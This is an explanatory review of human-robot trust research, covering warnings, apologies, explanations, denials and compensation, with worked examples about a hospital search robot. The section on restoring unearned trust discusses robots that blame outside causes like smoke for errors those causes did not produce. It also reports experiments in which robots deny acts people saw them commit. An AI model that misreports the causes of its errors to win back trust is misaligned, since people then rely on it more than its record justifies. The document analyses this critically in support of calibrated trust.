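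This suggests that the robot will lose less trust by warning Ruth about smoke she can see than by warning her for no apparent reason. But the car's alarms were about the road, while the robot's warnings are about its own ability, so even a reasonable warning might make Ruth think less of its searches. Lees and Lee also caution that drivers might find unnecessary alarms annoying after longer use. The system with the highest trust rating gave mostly unnecessary alarms (although the difference between 3.8 and 3.3 may be chance), so the ratings don't show that its drivers' trust was calibrated.

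### What the model leaves out

De Visser and colleagues say that the four outcomes describe single interactions. They connect these interactions over time using relationship equity, their term for the goodwill that grows or shrinks over a shared history. With the four outcomes alone, the robot would have no reason to treat its twelfth false alarm differently from its first, even though Ruth may well have stopped listening by then.

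Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, expect trust to shift continuously during a mission, for example as the robot moves nearer or further away or as people lose track of the situation. They object to treating trust as something that changes only when a notable event happens. The trust a task requires can change too. Ruth may trust the robot enough to let it search an empty corridor but not decide whether to abandon the search and help an injured person. None of the four outcomes covers this case, because it involves no error.

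The model also doesn't account for how serious an error is. Under Proposition 7, repair should be in proportion to the violation, but the four outcomes don't distinguish a short delay from an overlooked dummy. Tabatabaei and colleagues found that trust depended on the severity of the current failure and of the one before it. When the robot acknowledged that it had failed to grip a puzzle piece or had put one in the wrong place, people trusted it more than when it carried on as if nothing had happened. Acknowledging a 15-second freeze made no significant difference to trust.

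Some misses may not need a repair message. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, with five types of failure. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Some failures damaged the robot's perceived reliability more than others, and later successes restored it without any apology or explanation. After a small error, a robot might therefore do better to keep working without a repair message. The warning threshold can account for severity through C_miss, but it doesn't determine how much repair an error needs.

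A robot following the model must identify its limits before it acts. How well it can estimate its chance of error is a separate problem. It must also detect its errors afterwards. In Ward 3, the robot left a dummy behind and had no sign of the error until Ruth found the dummy. If she had never gone back, the robot would have counted the ward as a correct rejection.

De Visser and colleagues don't say how specific a warning must be either. *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) describes an online experiment in which 317 people judged a robot that had gone to fetch someone a can of Coke. In some versions, the robot first warned that "it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas" and then brought a Sprite, which is clearly a hit. If it had dropped the can instead, it would have expected an error but not the one it made, and it is unclear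 whether that would be a hit or a miss.

A robot that gives a vague warning like "I might be wrong" before every task will never fail to warn of an error. In the smoky building, it would have 20 hits and 80 false alarms. If we counted only hits, this robot would look better than one that says, "I can't see behind the beds in Ward 7." A fair test also has to count false alarms and measure whether the person could do anything useful with the warning.

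The Coke experiment couldn't measure the effect of false alarms, because nobody saw the robot give a warning and then bring the right drink. It also didn't test the second half of the advice for a hit, because the robot never referred back to its warning when it apologised for the wrong drink. It said "I thought this was Coke" whether or not it had given a warning.

Sometimes the robot shouldn't attempt the task at all. Webb and Hunt suggest lowering its autonomy when trust is too low for the situation, so that a person temporarily takes more control or the team reassigns the task. They want teams to agree before the mission on when to transfer control, and to set numerical thresholds if the robot itself will start the transfer. In the training exercise, the robot has a 35% chance of error in a smoky ward, far above the 5% at which Ruth should check by hand. If she is going to check every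 smoky ward anyway, the team could send the robot straight to the rooms with clear air.

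## How much trust does repair restore after an error?

If Ruth trusts the robot more an hour after it apologises for missing the dummy in Ward 3, the cause may be the apology, the rooms it has since searched correctly, or her annoyance fading over time. To isolate the apology's effect, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same error but gets no repair.

In a 2025 meta-analysis, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 studies with such a comparison, covering 3,763 participants. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that repair raised trust by a small but statistically significant amount. Apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect is "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and that researchers need to change direction.

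By convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which measures how much people's ratings vary. If the standard deviation is 1.3 points on a seven-point trust scale, a small effect adds about a quarter of a point. A randomly chosen person who heard a repair would then trust the robot more than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if repair had no effect.

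Effects of this size support Esterwood's view if the plan is to give every robot the same stock apology. But an average can hide repairs that work well in some situations and backfire in others. Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022), had already counted results of every kind:

| Method | Studies where it repaired trust | Studies where it didn't | Studies where it damaged trust |
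| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Explanations did poorly in this count, yet they were among the best methods in the meta-analysis. Some of the disagreement between studies is probably noise from small samples, although differences between robots, errors and messages matter too. An experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, and the studies in the meta-analysis averaged 171 people in total. Even if explanations had exactly the same small effect everywhere, most studies of that size would fail to detect it.

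### What each method needs in order to work

A robot that apologizes admits guilt, which can itself lower trust, and the apology restores trust only if the person believes that the robot will act differently in future. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don’t Believe You* (2019), explain why the effect of admitting guilt should depend on whether the error was one of competence or integrity. People give more weight to successes when they judge competence and to failures when they judge integrity. They still think a mathematician who solves a hard problem is good after a slip in addition, but they remember a student for cheating on a single exam. Admitting incompetence should therefore lower trust less than admitting dishonesty, so an apology should work better after a failure of competence and a denial after a failure of integrity.

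Kim and colleagues found this pattern among people in 2004. Their participants played hiring managers and watched an accountant respond to an accusation of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial if the alleged cause was ignorance of the tax code, but the reverse was true if it was deliberate misfiling.

Sebo and colleagues tried the same comparison with a robot. Their 82 participants each played ten rounds of a tablet game against Echo, a small humanoid robot, with both players shooting asteroids for points. Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant's spaceship, but then immobilised it anyway. It exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pushed the button.

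In the next round, participants could either retaliate by immobilising Echo or blast all the asteroids on the screen. Blasting earned about 90 points on average and immobilising earned 58, so retaliating usually meant giving up points. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate when Echo had gloated and then denied the act. By contrast, denial had been the better response to an accusation of dishonesty for the accountants.

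The likely reason is that denial needs doubt. The hiring managers couldn't know what the accountant had done, but Echo's opponents had watched it break its promise and celebrate. Esterwood and Robert note that most robot experiments leave little doubt about the cause of an error. They also point out that the study in which denial worked used audio stories, while the one in which it failed used video. A denial can even do worse than no repair, according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), and participants in *Would You Trust Me Now* (2025) felt more discomfort after a denial than after an apology or an offer of compensation. Ruth found the dummy in Ward 3 herself, so the hospital robot has nothing to gain by disputing it. (Sebo and colleagues had no group in which Echo stayed silent, so their experiment can't show whether the apology was better than nothing.)

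An explanation should help people predict when the robot will fail again. Such an explanation can lower trust as well as raise it, because the true cause may be worse than they had imagined. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which detailed, specific explanations restored more trust than general acknowledgements. Esterwood and Robert found that explanations worked less well after severe errors.

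A robot that makes a promise asks people to trust its future behaviour, so its next attempt tests that promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that a broken promise lowers trust more sharply than an error after a simpler repair. If the robot promises Ruth to scan smoky wards twice and then misses another dummy, both the miss and the failed promise give her reason to trust it less.

Compensation makes up for a loss with something of similar value. It suits losses whose value people can easily judge, such as penalty minutes, better than injuries. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a robot brought the wrong can of drink, people who saw service as a relationship responded better to an apology, while those who mainly wanted the job done responded better to compensation.

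The effect of a repair may also depend on how people see the robot's mind. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), apologies work better when people think the robot can feel emotion, and explanations work better when they think it has intentions. But a human-like appearance may not help. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which people saw less integrity in a human-like robot than in a machine-like one after both gave the same apologies, denials or promises, perhaps because people hold a human-like robot to a higher moral standard. The listener's character matters too, as people who were generally trusting were more receptive to apologies in *Would You Trust Me Now*.

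Studies disagree about when a robot should apologize. Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies work better soon after the error, but in Robinette and colleagues' simulated fires the effective apology came later, when people had to decide whether to follow the robot. An apology may need to be recent when people make that decision, however long ago the error was. It is also unclear how the severity of an error affects repair. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test whether a joke makes an apology more effective after a small error and less effective after a serious one.

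### Errors and deliberate choices

A robot can also harm its partner while working as designed, for example by choosing a faster route over a safer one. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues compared such choices with errors. In two simulated military missions, each of 44 students followed a virtual partner with an explosives sensor. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half.

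The partner's first instruction helped the students avoid an explosive. Soon after the second instruction, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the students but not harming them in the game. The partner then explained itself and, in both missions, acknowledged that it had put them in danger. In one mission, it admitted that it had given bad advice and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because "we were losing time". The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it and again after the explanation.

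| Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability (error) | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence (error) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity (error) | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Ability (choice) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence (choice) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity (choice) | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed its sensor, its benevolence and integrity ratings recovered almost completely, but its ability rating regained only 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost. When it described a deliberate choice, its ability rating rose a little and its benevolence rating kept falling. A single overall trust score would have hidden these differences. The students who heard about the choice had learned that their partner would put the mission ahead of their safety, so it was reasonable for them to rate its benevolence lower.

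The rise in the partner's ability rating after the first explanation is harder to justify. Kox and colleagues had expected that admitting to weak equipment would keep this rating down, because a weak sensor will probably miss the next explosive too. They suggest that accepting responsibility turned the explanation into a kind of apology, or made the partner seem aware of its situation and able to learn. Some students also distinguished the partner from its sensor. One wrote that the human soldier "trusted his device", and others reasoned similarly about the robot, although its sensor is part of it.

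Every student heard an explanation, so the experiment can't show how far the ratings would have recovered without one. The differences between the two missions are more informative, because the events were the same and only the explanation changed. The researchers found no difference between the soldier and the robot, but with 22 students in each group they could have missed a moderate one. Students also didn't find the soldier very lifelike, rating him 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 2.2 for the robot.

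### When saying nothing does almost as well

Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025), in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, compared silence with apology, denial, explanation and compensation in an online game, and concluded that compensation was the most effective repair. Nagy's master's thesis, *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (2023), gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 217 participants after exclusions.

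Each participant searched a maze for coins over seven rounds while a robot called Pepper searched another part of it out of sight. After each round, both chose whether to put their coins towards a team score or keep them. The team score grew only if both contributed, and a high team score earned the participant a bonus. Pepper cooperated for the first three rounds. In the last four, it either found no coins (a failure of competence) or found plenty and kept them (a failure of integrity), and it gave the same type of repair after each of these rounds. At the end, participants rated their trust in Pepper's performance and in its morals, each from 1 to 7.

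| Pepper's response | Performance trust, found nothing | Performance trust, kept coins | Moral trust, found nothing | Moral trust, kept coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation | 4.04 | 4.27 | 4.68 | 2.46 |
| Silence | 3.75 | 4.16 | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| Denial | 3.65 | 3.89 | 3.75 | 2.45 |
| Apology | 3.29 | 3.39 | 3.76 | 1.90 |
| Explanation | 3.05 | 3.47 | 3.83 | 2.80 |

Compensation produced significantly more performance trust than apology or explanation, but not significantly more than silence. Apologies and explanations, the best methods in the meta-analysis, had lower averages than silence in every column. When Pepper had kept the coins, moral trust was highest after silence, although no two methods differed significantly in moral trust.

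The wording may explain part of this. One of Pepper's explanations for keeping the coins was that it wanted to keep them for itself, which is honest but not very reassuring. When it found nothing, it blamed getting lost in one round, a lack of time in another and a faulty sensor in a third. These explanations are believable individually but sound like excuses together. Pepper also failed repeatedly, which makes any apology less convincing. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that no method fully restored a robot's perceived ability or integrity after three violations.

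To compensate for finding no coins, Pepper offered to find extra ones in the next round or to add some of its points to the team score. It then found none in any remaining round, so the experiment tested offers of compensation that the robot never honoured. Participants still gave this robot the highest average performance trust, though one would expect broken offers to do as much damage as broken promises. Perhaps the damage takes more than seven rounds to appear, or perhaps people gave Pepper credit for recognising the loss it had caused them.

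### How much trust returns without repair?

The clearest case of recovery after an explanation comes from a robot that refused to help. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was guiding someone out of the building, which the players couldn't see. Half of the players read only "I'm busy." The other half read that the robot couldn't come yet because it had to help someone evacuate first. The robot returned after 30 seconds in both versions, and the rest of the game was the same.

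The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game | Share of the loss regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

The explanation did little at first. Trust fell by more than 3 points in both groups, even though the players read the explanation during the refusal. Its benefit appeared over the following rounds. Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional reaction to a refusal is separate from the more considered judgement that follows. A researcher who measured trust only once, right after the message, might have concluded that explanations don't work.

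About half of the lost trust also returned without any explanation, as the robot came back and helped with more fires. In the comparison condition, the robot said "I'm busy" rather than staying silent, and that reply is curt enough that it may have annoyed people. If it did, the explanation would have had a smaller advantage over a more neutral reply.

The explanation showed hardly any benefit on the 20-question trust scale that players completed before and after the game, although it showed a large one on the single question asked during the game. Average trust on the longer scale fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues report that only the first drop was statistically significant and take this as further support for explanations. But the two drops are nearly the same size, and the first only just met the usual cut-off for significance.

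The betting experiment by Violette and colleagues measured recovery with no verbal repair at all. Its 326 participants watched a robot arm try to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Each bet was worth 2 dollars of their 10-dollar payment, and they rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. A confident bet on the robot scored +5 and a confident bet on the coin toss −5. The first video showed a failure, a failure followed at once by a success, or only a success. These are the average changes in score after that video:

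| What went wrong | Robot failed | Robot failed, then succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| It froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| It put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| It put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| It put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Nothing | – | +1.31 |

A robot that pushed the bottle and stopped lost 3.4 points, but one that then picked the bottle up and binned it lost none on average. Across all the failures, the researchers found no evidence that an earlier failure reduced the benefit of a later success. After watching two more successes, participants rated the robot as reliable again, whichever failure they had seen. The differences between types of failure are less certain than the recovery, because they narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The flask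 result makes sense because 42% of the people who saw that video thought the robot had done its job.

Success has an advantage over an apology because it shows what the robot can do. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites a meta-analysis of 69 studies in which a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. Trying to correct an error may help even if the attempt fails. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to correct its error, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing.

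Still, betting 2 dollars on a video is very different from relying on a robot in a fire. The participants also knew at once whether the bottle was in the bin. Ruth gets no such feedback about the rooms she doesn't check, so a run of successes there may do less to restore her trust. If she mistakes errors for successes, she may also regain more trust in the robot than it has earned.

### Do people forgive robots less than other people?

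Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that a robot's error reduced trust less than the same error by a person. If people expect machines to be perfect, the robot's error should have reduced trust more. Participants built structures from blocks, guided by either a person playing a scripted part or a robot with a human-like face. In the second of three rounds, the guide gave wrong instructions, and later apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

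Participants initially trusted the robot less than the person, but a mistake reduced their trust in the person more than their trust in the robot. Only trust in the robot then returned to its starting level. Because that trust had started lower and fallen less, its full recovery doesn't mean that people ended up trusting the robot more than the person. The clearest evidence is their willingness to rely on their teammate, which returned to its original level for the robot, even though the gap between robot and person widened again in the final round.

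Guo had predicted a larger fall for the robot, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result. Guo's participants also worked beside a real robot, while Kox and colleagues used virtual characters. But the study was small. Guo struggled to find 40 participants, recruited partly through friends, and had friends and a sister play the human teammate. Participants who knew their teammate, or had friends in common, might well start with more trust and take a mistake more personally. Everyone also got the same three-part repair, so its effect can't be separated from that of a good third round.

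A thesis can be reliable, and Nagy's led to a journal article. Guo's result is a good reason to doubt that people always judge robots more harshly, and Kox and colleagues' finding of no difference supports that doubt. But Guo's result is not enough to establish that people forgive robots more easily.

### Restoring trust the robot hasn't earned

The main objection to trust repair is that it can undo what people have just learned from an error. An apology, for example, pushed Ruth's estimate back up to 99. The students who heard about the weak sensor rated their partner's ability higher afterwards, and participants in the Pepper study put the most trust in a robot that never delivered what it offered.

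Kox and colleagues write that the goal is calibrated trust rather than maximum trust, and that a fall in trust is a sensible response to a malfunction. But they add that a team needs some trust to benefit from a robot, so repair is useful when an error makes people trust it too little. Webb and colleagues similarly suggest that in emergencies, "good enough" trust may be safer and more realistic than full recovery.

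A repair can meet the objection if it gives true information about the cause of the error. Suppose the error in Ward 3 leads Ruth to assume that the robot's reports are right only 60% of the time. The robot reports 90 storerooms clear, 30 of them smoky. As before, its reports are right 95% of the time without smoke and 65% of the time with it, a check takes 3 minutes, and a missed dummy adds 12 minutes.

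| What the robot does | What Ruth then believes | Storerooms she checks | Expected time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing | 60% right everywhere | All 90 | 270 min |
| Apologises | 85% right everywhere | None | 162 min |
| Explains the effect of smoke, with figures | 95% right without smoke, 65% with it | The 30 smoky ones | 126 min |

The apology helps here only because it happens to bring her estimate back to the robot's true average of 85. The words "I'm sorry" don't indicate whether her estimate should be 85 or 99. The explanation saves a further 36 minutes because it raises her trust in one kind of room much more than in the other.

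People may not draw the right conclusion from true information. "My sensor was too weak" was true within the game and was a reason to expect more missed explosives, but the partner didn't say to expect them. A more useful message would have explained what the weakness meant for the next instruction, such as which kinds of explosive the sensor was likely to miss.

Designers also have a reason to choose whichever cause people forgive most easily. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot gave different reasons for having departed from a person's directions. Blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. If a team tests several explanations and keeps the one with the highest trust score, it may well end up with a robot that blames smoke even for errors that smoke didn't cause. Comparing people's estimates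 for smoky and clear rooms with the robot's record would expose the problem, but Kox and colleagues, Nagy, and Webb and colleagues didn't ask for such estimates.

It also helps if people can check the explanation. The firefighting robot was telling the truth about the evacuation, but the players couldn't see the person it was helping, and an idle robot could have sent the same message. Ruth, by contrast, can look into Ward 3 and see how thick the smoke is.

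## Does a warning before an error soften the loss of trust?

Outside Ward 7, the hospital robot can warn Ruth that the smoke may hide a dummy, so she at least knows about the risk if it then misses one. Trust repair after an error has only a small effect on average, so a warning that prevented part of the damage would be valuable. In several experiments, people who had heard a warning trusted the robot more after its error than people who hadn't, though it is much less clear whether the robot deserved that extra trust.

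### A drone that states how sure it is

Kox and colleagues tested a warning and an apology in the same experiment. Participants watched first-person videos of two searches through abandoned buildings in virtual reality. In each building, a small drone flew ahead and gave advice on each of three floors. The drone in one building attached a percentage to all of its advice, while a different drone in the other building gave the same advice without percentages. Half of the participants heard each drone apologise after its error, and the other half heard nothing.

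| Floor | Drone with percentages | Drone without | What the participant met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "danger detected in this environment with 80% certainty" | "danger detected in this environment" | A laser booby trap or a safety ribbon |
| 2 | "clearance detected for this environment with 70% certainty" | "environment detected as clear" | A thief or a smoking explosive device |
| 3 | The same message with 75% certainty | The same message as on floor 2 | Not yet known at the last trust rating |

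The thief ran off and the device turned out to be defective, so the error on the second floor startled people without harming anyone. Participants rated their trust after the first floor, straight after the error, and again after the third piece of advice. Each time, they rated eight statements, such as "The drone provides good advice", from 1 to 6. These are the averages across both drones:

| | After the first floor | After the error | After the third advice |
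| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| 65 soldiers | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Before the error, the civilians' average trust in the two drones differed by only 0.04 points. After it, they trusted the drone that stated percentages 0.43 points more, and the difference was still 0.35 at the end. Trust fell by 1.72 points on average, so stating a percentage reduced the loss by about a quarter.

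The civilians' trust then rose by 0.80 points if the drone apologised and by 0.34 if it didn't. The difference between these rises, 0.46 points, is a better estimate of the apology's effect than the final gap of 0.74 points between the groups, because the group that heard the apology was already 0.29 points higher beforehand, probably by chance. The apology had no significantly greater effect when the drone had stated its uncertainty before the error, but with 32 civilians in each apology group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest interaction.

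The percentages therefore reduced the fall in trust without lowering the first trust rating, which is odd for trust dampening. One reason may be that the first rating came after the drone had correctly warned about the trap or the ribbon, and that success may have hidden an earlier drop.

Soldiers also trusted the drone more over the whole search when it gave percentages (3.54 against 3.35). But among soldiers, neither the smaller fall in trust after the error nor the effect of the apology was statistically significant. In a discussion afterwards, some said that it is normal in the military to admit "I was wrong" but unusual to say "I am sorry". That could explain why the apology had no significant effect, although it doesn't explain the weaker effect of the percentages.

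Kox and colleagues' conclusion that stated uncertainty did not soften the fall in trust for soldiers is too strong. The result was in the expected direction overall and would have arisen by chance about 9% of the time if there were no effect, so it is inconclusive. The researchers also analysed soldiers and civilians separately, but a significant result for civilians and a non-significant one for soldiers don't establish that the groups differ.

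### Did the drone deserve the extra trust?

Both drones made the same error, but the civilians were more forgiving of the one that had expressed uncertainty. They were arguably right, because a drone that says it is only 70% sure the floor is clear gives its partner more information than one that simply reports it clear, which makes it a more useful teammate.

However, the drone got credit for admitting a risk that it didn't account for in its advice. A 70% chance that a floor is clear leaves a 30% chance that it isn't, which is a good reason to go slowly in a building with booby traps and explosives. But the drone advised people to move forward, just as the other drone did.

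The experiment can't settle the matter because it didn't measure calibration, and three pieces of advice are far too few to show whether reports made with 70% certainty are right 70% of the time. Participants also watched a recording and had no decisions to make, so they couldn't slow down or check a room after hearing a low percentage.

Kox and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Helldin and colleagues that did measure behaviour. Drivers who were shown an automated car's uncertainty spent more time on other tasks, but took over faster when needed. This is closer to what a designer should want from a warning, and a single trust score would not have shown either effect.

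It is also debatable whether "70% certainty" counts as a warning. In de Visser and colleagues' theory, dampening suits an error that the robot expects, but a drone that is 70% sure expects to be right, so its error was strictly a miss. The result supports the general idea that lower expectations protect trust, but it doesn't directly test the theory's prediction about expected errors.

### Why a warning might work

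A failure damages trust partly because it is evidence that the robot isn't very good. A warning can weaken that evidence by showing that even a good robot might fail at this task. Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, makes this argument precise. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose Maya, a new partner, is 80% sure that the hospital robot is a reliable model and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is an unreliable one. In an ordinary room, a reliable robot fails 5% of the time and an unreliable one 40%. If the robot fails without a warning, her belief that it is reliable should become

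(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.12 = 0.33.

Now suppose the robot first warns her that the room is full of smoke. She accepts that in such a room a reliable robot fails 30% of the time and an unreliable one 50%. If it fails, her belief should become

(0.8 × 0.30) / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 0.24 / 0.34 = 0.71.

| | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the robot is reliable, before the search | 80% | 80% |
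| Expected chance of failure in this room | 12% | 34% |
| Belief that the robot is reliable, after a failure | 33% | 71% |

Without a warning, a failure is eight times as likely to come from an unreliable robot as from a reliable one. With the warning, it is less than twice as likely, so Maya learns much less from the failure about whether her robot is reliable.

The example also shows how a warning could be useful without changing a trust rating. Maya's opinion of the robot stays at 80% when she hears about the smoke, but the chance of failure she expects in this room rises from 12% to 34%. In the training exercise, checking a storeroom by hand is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 25%, so she would check this one after the warning but not without it. Her rating of a statement like "The drone provides good advice" measures her general opinion, so it could miss the change completely.

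All this assumes that Maya doesn't hold the warning itself against the robot. If she does, a warning can make the loss of trust slightly worse. Suppose she believes that reliable robots warn people before 10% of their tasks and unreliable ones before 40%. A warning then immediately lowers her belief that the robot is reliable from 80% to 50%, and a failure lowers it further to 38%. If the robot had failed without warning her, she would have ended at 43%, because she would have taken its silence as a sign of reliability.

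Kox and colleagues suggest that people have to accept an unpredictable world but may be less tolerant of uncertainty that comes from the drone's own limited ability. Smoke affects every robot's camera, so a warning about smoke should reduce trust in a robot less than a warning about its poor software.

The protection is also justified only if the warning is true. If the robot blames smoke when the air is clear, Maya's trust ends at 71%, although the evidence justifies only 33%.

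### Warnings in earlier experiments

In the Coke experiment by Lee and colleagues, some participants read that the robot had warned its customer, Chris, before it brought the wrong drink. The researchers suspected that people assume tasks that are easy for them, such as telling a Coke from a Sprite, are also easy for robots. The warning partly corrected this assumption. On a scale from 1 (very difficult for the robot) to 5 (very easy), people who had read the warning rated the task 2.4, compared with 2.8 for the others. In Maya's terms, the warning raised people's estimate of how often any robot would fail.

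The next table compares people's ratings, from 1 to 5, after the robot had brought a Sprite.

| | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the robot | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Robot's competence | 3.03 | 3.27 |
| Robot's politeness | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| Liking for the robot | 3.28 | 3.61 |
| Chris's satisfaction with the service | 2.33 | 2.52 |
| Chris's willingness to use it again | 2.94 | 2.97 |

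The warning significantly improved the first four ratings but not the last two. It made people think better of the robot, but they didn't expect Chris to be any happier with the wrong drink, which is reasonable, since Chris still wanted a Coke.

Trust averaged 3.81 when the robot brought the right drink and 2.86 when it brought the wrong one with no warning, apology or other remedy. The error therefore lowered trust by nearly a full point, and the warning prevented 0.28 points of that loss, a little under a third. An apology raised trust by only 0.17 points compared with no remedy, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that warnings work better than apologies, because the comparison of warnings included about twice as many people and could detect smaller effects.

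The Bayesian example is only about ability, so it doesn't explain the gains in politeness and liking. People may also have valued the robot's candour. If so, a warning can protect trust both by making a failure less surprising and by making the robot seem honest. Both effects could also have contributed to Kox and colleagues' result, since their trust scale included the statement "The drone cares about my wellbeing".

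Only the versions with a warning said that the robot, as it looked at the cans, "is confused because there are multiple cans". Readers of those versions therefore got an explanation from the narrator as well as a warning from the robot, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, gave some people much fuller information and used a more realistic task. In their second experiment, 47 people played a game on a tablet while a simulated automated car drove them along a motorway. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through, signalled, and stopped at the side of the road. Before the drive, some people had practised a malfunction and learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the car's sensors. The others knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong.

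Among those whose car malfunctioned, trust changed as follows on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Before the malfunction | Just after it | After the next stretch of driving | End of the drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little information (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Full information (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust dipped significantly in the first group but not in the second. As in the house search, the information did not significantly lower trust at the start (an average of 5.19 for everyone who had received it and 5.33 for everyone else). The information prevented a short dip, but by the end of the drive the two groups in the table trusted the car about equally. Even a short dip could matter on a real road if it led someone to switch off a car that was driving well.

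With so few drivers, these averages are rough. The informed drivers had also been through the malfunction once, so the second one may have bothered them less whatever they had learned about its cause. But the first experiment in the same paper makes this less likely. There, everyone practised a malfunction without learning the reason for it. When the car malfunctioned again during the main drive, the trust of the 16 people affected still fell from 5.69 to 5.06 before recovering. Practice alone evidently didn't prevent a dip, so the explanation of the cause probably helped. (The two experiments differed in other ways, including the game that people played, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

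The first experiment also shows that an alert can lower trust. When the car first reached the limit of what it could handle and asked the driver to take over, average trust among the 31 drivers fell from 5.52 to 5.28, even though no error had occurred. Trust returned to 5.52 once the car was driving itself again. After a second request, it fell and had not recovered by the last rating. A request to take over interrupts what people are doing, whereas a percentage attached to a drone's report requires no action. This may be why stating uncertainty did not seem to lower trust in the drone.

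In a study by Laurel Riek, described in UC Santa Cruz's *Robotic etiquette*, people worked with a mobile robot to hang a large banner, and the robot deliberately made mistakes such as dropping its end. People who had been warned that it might malfunction recovered more quickly from the errors. A similarly general caution did not prevent near-perfect ratings in the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because a general caution may not lower people's trust while the robot works well but may still help them cope when it fails.

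### Low expectations without a warning

People can also expect little of a robot because of how someone described it or because they have seen it fail. In *Judging a bot by its cover* (2010), researchers raised or lowered the expectations of 24 people before they met one of two robotic pets, Pleo or AIBO. Those with lower expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent.

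A bad first impression shouldn't always have this effect, however. Suppose Maya has watched the robot fail several times and starts out only 50% sure that it is reliable. If it then fails in an ordinary room without a warning, her belief should drop to 11%. It falls by less than when she started at 80% (39 percentage points rather than 47), but it also ends up lower (11% rather than 33%). The warning about smoke worked better because it lowered her expectations for one room without making her think the robot was less reliable overall.

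Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, changed people's expectations in this second way. They ran two online studies with about 600 people in total, using two robots. Furhat is a stationary robot with a human-like face projected from inside its head, and Pepper is a humanoid on wheels whose face doesn't move. The first study confirmed that a short video of the robot working in a restaurant could raise or lower people's opinion of it. The robot worked perfectly in one version of the video, and in the other it misunderstood people, broke social rules and shut down mid-task.

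In the second study, 415 people watched one of these videos and then saw the same robot fail three times in a museum. For half of them, the robot explained each failure, saying, for example, "Sorry, the object was too heavy for me to carry."

When Furhat explained its failures, people who had started with low expectations were more satisfied with the explanations than people who had started with high ones (3.56 against 3.25 out of 5). They also rated Furhat as significantly more expressive, but the paper reports the same median for both groups, so the size of this difference is unclear. Expectations made no significant difference to the ratings of Furhat when it gave no explanations, or to the ratings of Pepper with or without them.

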